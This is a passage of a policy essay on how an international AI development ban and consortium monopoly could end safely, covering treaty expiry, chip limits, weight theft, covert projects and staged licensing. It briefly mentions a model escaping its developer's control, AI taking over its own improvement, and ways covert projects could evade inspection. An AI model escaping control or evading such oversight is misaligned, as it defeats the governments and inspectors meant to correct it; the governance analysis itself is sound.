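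*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports an experiment on when cooperation breaks down before a known end. Students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Each player always earned 51 points a round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 63 points and the partner got 22 when the temptation to defect was weak, or 87 and 5 when it was strong.

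A player in these games has to decide how far to trust a stranger. In the eight-round game with a weak temptation, a player who uses a grim trigger with a partner who does the same earns 408 points, 72 more than by always defecting. If the partner always defects, the grim trigger earns 17 points less than always defecting. The grim trigger is therefore the better of these two strategies if the chance that the partner also uses it is above 17/89, or about 19%. In the four-round game with a strong temptation, the grim trigger never earns more than always defecting, so a player has no reason to prefer it even with complete trust in the partner.

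| Temptation | Rounds | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Strong | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Weak | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Weak | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round, but many students cooperated in the first, contrary to the prediction of backward induction. Over time, they learned to cooperate early and defect near the end. In the eight-round game with a weak temptation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated how these students would have played with the strong temptation, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

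Students playing for about $12 to $35 are a poor model of governments deciding whether to risk a war or lose control of AI. Still, the experiments suggest that a treaty with a known end could hold for years and then break down shortly before the end, and that reducing the reward for a head start would help.

### Two arms treaties that ended on a known date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers, and the London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. Britain, the United States and Japan started no new battleships between 1923 and 1936. The London limits were due to expire on 31 December 1936, and the Washington limits ended the same day because Japan had given notice of withdrawal.

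Japan began preparing well before then. In October 1934, two months before giving notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship far heavier than the 35,000 tons the Washington treaty allowed. The result was the Yamato, which displaced over 60,000 tons. Japan had also built cruisers with guns small enough for the London limits but designed them to take larger ones later. It designed several support ships for quick conversion into aircraft carriers.

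Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits ended. The United States and Japan each started one later that year. Britain and the United States had agreed to a weaker successor treaty in 1936, but Japan refused to join.

The members largely respected the limits on new battleships for over a decade, then prepared to exceed them as the end approached, much as the students did. Japan's navy resented having a smaller quota than Britain and the United States and would probably have rejected the limits anyway, so the expiry date wasn't the main cause. Its designers mostly used the date to plan when they could start building.

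New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). It also limited each country to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve and deploy it suddenly. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded every launcher fully. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but loading more warheads onto its submarines would take many months.

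Some of the American preparation for the end of New START was public. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work such as reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work could start after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. Inspection had weakened much earlier. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, and the United States responded in kind. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they found no large violation.

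In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for another year. The United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

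The two governments have made little progress towards a replacement since then. Six months after the expiry, a source told Коммерсантъ that the two were holding no arms control talks (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

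New START's expiry does not seem to have set off an immediate rush to deploy more long-range nuclear weapons, although outsiders can't be sure without the treaty's data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to rely more on short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty never covered. This policy could weaken the case for the larger long-range force that some members of Congress want immediately.

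An expiry date also gives supporters of a build-up a convenient occasion to push for it. *Life after New START*, an analyst's forecast, predicted that the United States would eventually load more warheads, but argued that the decision would be harder to justify once the date had passed quietly. Finke similarly warns that the end of an AI agreement could attract lobbying over whether to renew it.

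The quiet first months after New START expired are only mildly reassuring for AI. The United States and Russia can already destroy each other, so a few hundred extra warheads gain either side very little. By contrast, a government with a large lead in AI could use its systems to speed up its research and increase the lead.

### What members could prepare

Chips would be the easiest thing to stockpile. A million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than 12 days. A rival that began building a data centre on opening day would be about four months behind, even if it matched the fastest pace so far. Finke notes that the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months.

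If each chip draws about a kilowatt, a million of them need a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power lines, substations and cooling equipment are hard to hide, but they don't show what the chips will be used for. A member could truthfully say it was building a site to run existing models, then switch it to training the day the ban ended.

Hidden research would be harder to find because much of it needs few chips. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a member that secretly got two years ahead would need only a ninth as many chips as its rivals to get the same result. Scher and colleagues would look for banned research partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but a small, loyal team might escape both.

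Members could also recruit the consortium's researchers before the ban ended. A government might hire them for permitted work and reassign them once the ban ended, or promise them jobs while they still worked for the consortium. Researchers who had been promised jobs would have a reason to keep their best ideas for their next employer. If many left at once, the consortium would also lose safety staff just when other developers needed their help. The consortium could pay a large bonus to staff who stayed for a year after the ban ended and require all staff to report job offers, though a private promise would be hard to detect.

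Most preparations for training look like ordinary business. Finke points out that if developers are confident an agreement won't be renewed, its limits might have to cover preparation as well as training, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

### Reducing the reward for a head start

A fixed term gives members a date to prepare for. A release condition makes the end date uncertain at first, but the uncertainty shrinks as the evidence improves, and by the time the commission is ready to rule, everyone will have a good idea of when the ban will end.

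The members could restore some uncertainty with a public lottery. Once the commission had certified the conditions and governments had voted to open the field, a draw every three months would have a 20% chance of ending exclusivity. This would satisfy the grim-trigger condition for T = 11 if inspectors could find cheating within three months. The average wait would be 15 months, with an 11% chance of waiting more than two and a half years. A deadline would prevent very long waits but bring back the problem of a known end. Governments are also unlikely to leave such an important decision to chance, and a lottery would delay the benefits of opening after experts had judged it safe.

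A gradual end is more practical. If the compute cap rises in steps, a member that cheats gains only a temporary lead at one level and risks being excluded from the next. If smaller steps reduce T, the payoff from cheating, from 11 to 5, the minimum probability of continuation needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The last step should be the smallest, because the other members will have no later step to withhold from a cheater.

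Equal access to the consortium's results would also make secret research less valuable. On opening day, every licensed developer could receive the same safety methods and technical help, under security rules that keep the material from the public. The member hosting the consortium should get nothing early. But equal access could make stockpiling chips more attractive, because if everyone has the same methods, the developer with the most chips will probably be ahead. The members would therefore need to limit chips as well.

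Scher and colleagues propose tracking new AI chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Tracking would stop members from hiding chips but not from openly buying too many. The treaty could therefore limit how many chips factories produce each year and how many each member may hold beyond its normal needs, much as New START limited undeployed launchers. With 100,000 spare chips instead of a million, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days, giving other members time to respond.

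Production limits would raise the price of ordinary AI services and hurt the countries that make chips. Members would also argue about how many chips they normally need, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. Even a strict limit on spare chips would fail if a government could stop its ordinary services and use their chips for training, so inspectors would still have to sample what the chips were computing.

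Inspection should continue after exclusivity ends, so that members can punish cheating even in the last year. With T = 11 and R = 3, a member that races alone in that year gains 8 points. If inspectors have a 50% chance of proving it later, the punishment must take away at least 16 points. If they have an 80% chance, 10 points is enough. The punishment could be a ban on buying new chips or a long wait for a frontier licence. Developers would have to keep records of what their chips did, and inspectors would need the right to examine those records for several years.

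The inspection rules should be in a separate agreement that doesn't expire with exclusivity. A powerful country could still refuse to cooperate, as Russia did when it suspended New START. Inspection would also do little against a member whose secret project had already given it a decisive lead, so the members should rely mainly on detecting such projects early and limiting how large a lead any member could gain, with later punishment as an additional deterrent.

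### Lawful investors need to plan

A company may reasonably object that it can't invest in frontier AI if nobody will say when the ban ends. Suppose it borrows $10 billion at 8% interest to build a site that earns nothing until the ban ends. After five years it will owe about $14.7 billion. If exclusivity has a 20% chance of ending each year, the company has about a 33% chance of waiting more than five years. Only very rich companies and governments could take that risk, so an uncertain end date might leave the field with fewer competitors when it opened.

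The problem is smaller than this example suggests, because a company could use the same chips and power to run existing models or train smaller ones in the meantime. Uncertainty also discourages some investment in racing, which the treaty is meant to prevent. But it may also lead companies to put off useful preparation, such as improving security or training engineers to use the consortium's safety methods.

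Members could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the licence terms, security standards and size of each step years in advance, even if they kept the date open. They could also let companies register sites and build them openly while inspectors made sure that nobody used them for frontier training. Once the members had chosen a date, they could give everyone the same four months' notice. Inspectors would have to check the registered sites most often during those months, because everyone would know when the restrictions were due to end.

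Registration would favour companies that could afford to build early, and a chip limit would only partly correct this advantage. Members could pay to train outside engineers in the safety methods before the opening, because a company that doesn't know when it will need those engineers has little reason to train them itself.

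## Preparing for a monopoly that breaks down early

The monopoly may end before the members can choose an opening date. Someone could steal the consortium's model, a member could leave, an outsider could catch up, or a hidden project could succeed. Even if everyone obeys the ban, training methods could improve until it no longer covers dangerous models.

### Theft, withdrawal and hidden projects

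Stolen weights could end the monopoly suddenly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Governments might still stop stolen weights from spreading if the thief shares them with a few allies, but would have little chance once the weights were online. The most damaging theft might be of a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to find better methods without a large training run.

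The effect of a withdrawal depends on who leaves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A consortium that kept working might stay ahead for longer.

A covert project needs AI chips, and most of the world's supply is in the United States, but smugglers can move a lot of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

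A project could also split a large run across many small sites, each within the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites and asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, though skilled cheaters might disguise these transfers.

### How a fixed cap loses its force

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold (3⁵) in five years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that originally took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

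Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability, which is close to what governments would want to know about an outsider trying to catch up.

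The newest of these comparisons, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates. One, based on 231 language models, implies a rate of about 2.7-fold a year, and another, based on falling prices, implies about 3.2-fold. A third is only about 1.1-fold because it leaves out improvements that work better in larger training runs.

That low figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that most measured progress may depend on growing compute. For example, switching from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small experiments and 26 in experiments 30 times larger. If future improvements work the same way, a compute cap would stay effective for longer, because developers below it would never reach the scale at which the new methods help most.

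The table shows what each rate would mean for a fixed cap. It also shows how long an outsider would take to match the consortium's founding model if the outsider began with a thousandth of the compute needed. The last column assumes the outsider's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide additions of computing power.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain under a fixed cap after five years | Catch-up time with no new chips | Catch-up time with 2.5-fold yearly growth |
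|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 72 years | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 3 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 778 million-fold | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

Restricting chips therefore helps most when methods improve slowly. At the faster rates, it buys only months.

Lowering the cap would keep it effective only until inspectors had to monitor single chips, which would happen in about ten years at the threefold rate or five at the tenfold rate.

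The consortium could also speed up the erosion by selling access to its models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's post cites an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. That 33-fold reduction equals about three years of progress at the threefold rate. The consortium would need to watch for customers who collect its models' answers in bulk.

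There are signs that progress has sped up this year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this, so the trend doesn't show how fast a fixed cap would erode.

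Governments would be unwise to write any of these rates into a treaty. Instead, they could have a secure team build the most capable model possible just below the cap each year. If that model passed a test that only the consortium's models had passed before, the cap would be too high.

### How fast capabilities spread without a ban

Some companies release models with open weights, which anyone can download, while others keep theirs closed. The time open models take to match closed ones is a rough guide to how fast capabilities spread when nobody forbids it.

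Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models. Since January, the best open models have been an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

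The gap is somewhat longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 about where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Even a model that trails by this much can be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in *The Epoch Brief* in which GLM-5.3 used security patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

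A ban should make the gap much longer, since outsiders couldn't lawfully train at the frontier. These figures also leave out models that companies keep private, so the true gap may already be longer. After a collapse, however, outsiders with enough chips might need only months to match any model the consortium had sold to the public, and anyone who stole the model could use it immediately. Hospitals and power companies therefore need to start repairing their systems before the ban fails.

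### Leaving with four months' notice or twelve

Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal protects a member's freedom to respond when an outsider starts building a frontier data centre. It does less for the members who stay, because the country that leaves keeps its chips, researchers and whatever it has learned. Four months is also fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

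Scher and colleagues' draft would require a country to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the country would have to surrender or disable its AI chips. After it left, the coalition could still impose sanctions on it and, if necessary, disrupt its attempts to build superintelligence. These terms protect everyone else from the country that leaves, but they also make lawful withdrawal nearly useless to a government that wants to build frontier AI. A government determined to do so would probably leave without notice or cheat in secret.

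Enforcing such terms is hard even against a weak country. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would also be willing to punish violators. That may be true of the members who stay, but a government that leaves may have stopped worrying. If the United States left, the other members couldn't seize its AI chips, which are most of the world's supply, without risking a nuclear war. They couldn't enforce Finke's terms either, because the United States could start training on the day it gave notice.

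Against a great power, the members should rely on measures that don't need its cooperation. They could stop selling it chips and chip-making machines, cut off its access to weights stored abroad, and withhold renewal codes for any chips that regularly need them. A supply boycott would hurt the United States over several years, but its existing chips would keep working.

A treaty could set different notice periods depending on why a country withdraws. It might require four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a frontier site, and twelve months in all other cases. It could also borrow a rule from the treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a withdrawing country that is in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

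### The atomic monopoly and the end of CoCom

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Two of its leading science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take as long as 20 years, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium.

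In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. It offered to give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. The talks failed, and the two governments had no agreement when the American monopoly ended.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, although an American aircraft had collected fallout from the test more than two weeks earlier. President Truman expanded bomb production and then backed work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union was also pursuing.

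Groves mistakenly treated the shortage of one material as a lasting barrier, and a consortium that relied too heavily on chip controls could do the same. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium after spies gave it the American bomb design, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only computers to run them.

CoCom was a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries. Any member could veto another's request to sell a restricted item. After the Cold War, the members closed it on 31 March 1994 without a replacement. They didn't agree to create one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, until December 1995, and it began work in 1996. The negotiations took longer partly because the United States wanted Russia to limit its arms sales to Iran before joining.

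In the meantime, the former CoCom members continued to apply its lists through their national laws. But they had given up the veto and never got it back. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself what to sell. An AI treaty should keep its inspections and chip controls in force until a successor is working, because governments may not agree to such intrusive rules a second time.

### A plan for early failure

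Barnett warns that governments may see no clear sign before they pass a point of no return. They should therefore agree in advance to act on weak evidence, at least when the first step is small. For each failure, the table includes Barnett's judgement of how hard its nearest equivalent would be to reverse.

| Failure | Early sign | First response | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Unexplained data transfers, or an unknown model that behaves like the consortium's | Warn every member and search for copies | Almost impossible after release |
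| A member's withdrawal | Delayed inspections or unusual chip purchases | Restrict access to weights and start talks | Possible if the member accepts inspection again |
| An outsider catching up | Models that match the consortium's from a year earlier | Offer membership in return for inspection | Difficult once chips have spread |
| A covert project | Missing chips, or researchers who stop publishing | Inspect suspected sites without warning | Difficult if the chips are hidden |
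| Falling compute needs | Models below the cap that pass frontier tests | Lower the cap | Almost impossible |

The independent evaluator could have the power to declare an alert, which would send the evidence to every member, tighten security around the weights and open suspected sites to inspection for 30 days. Only governments should be able to extend the alert, punish a country or change the ban, and the accused member should have no vote. An alert about an outsider shouldn't automatically stop the consortium's own work, because a rival could then halt that work by staging an incident.

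Even if exclusivity collapsed, governments should keep tracking chips, inspecting large data centres and banning the most dangerous biological work. They should also forbid training beyond the highest capability already available outside the consortium. If that capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, they would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, even on small groups of chips. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

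A failing ban can be worse than a controlled opening, because it holds back careful developers while those who ignore it continue. Suppose four covert projects each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 8%. Licensing 20 careful developers, each with a 0.1% chance, would add about two percentage points. But a covert project that accepted inspection in return for a licence might cut its own risk to 0.5%, a reduction of 1.5 points. With these invented figures, opening early is safer only if at least two of the four projects accept inspection.

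A company that worked in secret because it had no lawful way to compete might accept such an offer, but a secret military programme probably wouldn't. Governments should therefore find out who is behind a covert project before they respond by opening the field. If someone has published the model's weights, governments could license work up to that model's capability level and keep the ban on anything more capable, then raise the limit in stages.

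A promise to open the field after a leak would also give people who want the ban to end a reason to leak the weights. The treaty could discourage this by making any company or government responsible for a leak wait longest for a frontier licence, although investigators may never find out who did it.

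## Opening frontier development to others in stages

If the monopoly lasts until governments choose to end it, they can lift the ban in stages. Finke imagines a compute cap that rises gradually, with a separate condition for each increase, until it is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. Small steps reduce the reward for a head start and let governments see how other developers behave while mistakes are still easy to correct.

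### Five steps from inspection to the frontier

A staged opening could follow this order:

1. Outside researchers inspect the consortium's models, records and safety method.
2. Vetted users get access to the models, but not to the weights.
3. A few licensed developers train models above the old cap but well below the consortium's best.
4. The cap for licensed developers rises.
5. Licensed developers reach the frontier.

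Each step gives outsiders more power than the last and tests something the next step relies on. Inspectors can find out whether the consortium has written down its safety method clearly enough for outsiders to follow. Users will discover failures the consortium's staff didn't think to look for. Licensed developers can then try the method on models whose abilities the consortium already understands, so they don't have to deal with unfamiliar capabilities while they are still inexperienced.

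Developers could arguably be let in before users, because a frontier model could help a user plan a cyberattack immediately, while a developer that trains a weaker model adds little to what already exists. But users are easier to cut off. The consortium can monitor their requests and close an account in seconds, whereas a developer has its own copy of whatever it trains.

| Step | What governments can reverse | What they can't reverse |
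|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Researchers' access | What the researchers learned |
| Vetted use | Users' accounts | Work already done, including small models trained on the answers |
| Licensed training below the frontier | Licences, and weights that inspectors can lock away | Leaked copies and engineers' experience |
| A higher cap | Permission for new runs | Leaked copies of models trained under it |
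| Work at the frontier | Permission for new runs | Any lead a developer has already used to get further ahead |

Publishing weights isn't on the list because governments can't reverse it. Once strangers have copied a model, governments can't cut off access by closing an account or withdrawing a licence, and anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to release a model's weights, but it doesn't specify whether this covers models that outsiders train with permission. Every licence should therefore forbid publishing weights, though governments could make exceptions for individual models that testers have tried and failed to retrain for harmful uses.

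Even inspection is difficult, because inspectors may be unable to publish their best evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. A consortium could redact reports for the same reason, so member governments would need unredacted copies.

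### Tiered access in 2026

Anthropic has already tried something like the second step. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

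On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November the company offered one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, which had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2.

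So a developer that keeps a model's weights can let different users use more or less of the model's ability, and can change those limits later. But the restricted period lasted only about two months, which is very little time for a hospital to repair its computers. Anthropic also decided alone when to end it. Anthropic had competitors, and open models were only about half a year behind on hacking, so a longer restriction might have achieved little. A consortium protected by a ban could wait until defenders had finished their repairs.

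Vetting users doesn't prevent accidents either, as AISI's incident with Mythos 5 showed.

### A schedule starting from 10^27 FLOP

Forethought's draft already has a provision that the third step could build on. A member with approval to train above 10^27 FLOP would still have to let the project verify that the member isn't giving the AI the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The first licences could keep that restriction, and governments could remove it at the last step.

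Suppose the consortium's best model took 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Two fivefold rises followed by two twofold rises would bring the threshold up to that level, since 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 100. The early rises can be larger because the consortium has years of experience with models in that range. The later ones should be smaller to discourage cheating near the end.

Any cap on the actual number of training calculations loosens as training methods improve, because the same number of calculations then produces a more capable model. The schedule's limits should therefore be in effective compute, which here means the number of calculations it would have taken to train a model with the methods available on opening day. The table assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year.

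| Year | Licensed developers | Limit in opening-day terms (FLOP) | The same limit in actual FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 8.3 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 × 10^28 | 5.6 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 24 | 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^27 |

The limit on actual calculations falls after the second year, although the models it allows keep getting stronger. If governments applied the planned rises to actual calculations, licensed developers could match the consortium's opening-day model about three months into the second year, about 21 months ahead of plan. Nobody can predict the rate of improvement, so an evaluator would have to recalculate the limit every year, or sooner after a breakthrough.

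The consortium would also have to stop at 10^29 in opening-day terms until the others caught up. Otherwise, better methods alone could put it 27 times further ahead by the start of the fourth year. A freeze would leave some of the world's best researchers without frontier work, but they could help licensed developers in the meantime. The members should end the freeze if a project outside the treaty was about to overtake them.

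In each year, developers might train for four months, spend two on tests and repairs, and then serve vetted customers for six. Before the next rise, the certifier would have to find that:

- every new model had passed its alignment tests, and inspectors had confirmed that its developer used the safety method;
- inspectors had accounted for every licensed developer's chips;
- each developer had stopped a live training run within an hour of an unannounced order;
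- no developer had hidden a serious incident.

If one developer failed a drill or filed a late report, it would be excluded from the next rise in the cap. If two developers followed the safety method and had the same failure, all new runs would stop, because the method itself might be at fault. If weights were stolen, a run exceeded the limit or a model escaped its developer's control, the cap would return to the previous year's level in opening-day terms, and inspectors would lock away any models above it.

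The independent evaluator could order a 30-day stop, after which governments would have to vote to extend it or to lower the cap. The stop should be short in case someone stages an incident to block the opening. If governments couldn't agree on the next increase, the existing cap would stay, still adjusted for better methods. Developers that reported their own incidents quickly should face much lighter penalties than those that inspectors caught, or few would report anything.

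A perfect record under this schedule would still be weak evidence of safety. By the last rise, the developers would have 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 developer-years of experience. If none had had a serious incident, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the rate of serious incidents of 3/21, or about 14% per developer per year. At that rate, 24 developers would average three or four a year. The schedule is better at exposing a bad method or a careless developer than at showing that the whole field is safe, so governments would still need the evidence in the safety case.

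### How long a new model should wait

A licensed developer could use each new model to design the next, and build several generations before anybody understood the first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

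Over four generations, a 14-day wait adds 56 days and a 90-day wait adds almost a year. The longer wait would fit inside the schedule's twelve-month stages, during the tests and the first weeks of vetted use. It wouldn't catch every problem, but it would keep a model's flaws from passing to a successor before anybody had looked for them.

Inspectors would also need to know whether a developer was following the rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research the AI does, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its computing power. Independent evaluators working inside the company would check the figures. A sudden jump in the share of research done by AI would be a good reason to inspect.

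### Choosing a yardstick

Amodei's rule applies only to a "much stronger" model, so someone has to measure strength, and compute is just a proxy for it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed an alternative measure that OpenAI already tracks internally.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the model's log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

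−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 is equivalent to choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. These differences are small, so a measurement error of a few hundredths could put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

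Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed basing shared rules on this measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman gave no number and didn't specify who would check or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A consortium treaty could provide inspectors and set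 penalties.

A big advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit automatically accounts for better pretraining methods. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions from a third of the computation, the model's perplexity stays the same, so the limit doesn't need to be updated.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own perplexity scores on 4 December but raised three objections to using such scores as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and learns from the results. Perplexity measures only the first stage, pretraining, so a developer that had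 reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its score.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have stopped very little of it.

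Comparing scores between companies is difficult too. Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code. A treaty's evaluator could fix part of this by giving every model the same secret text and averaging scores per character instead of per token. It would have to replace the text regularly in case someone leaked it into a training set.

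Governments could instead limit what a model can do. Finke's examples are copying itself without help, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing a large share of today's mental work. These abilities are much closer to what people fear, but nobody has defined them in a way that a determined developer couldn't get around. Tests of what models can do also become less useful over time. The title of a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

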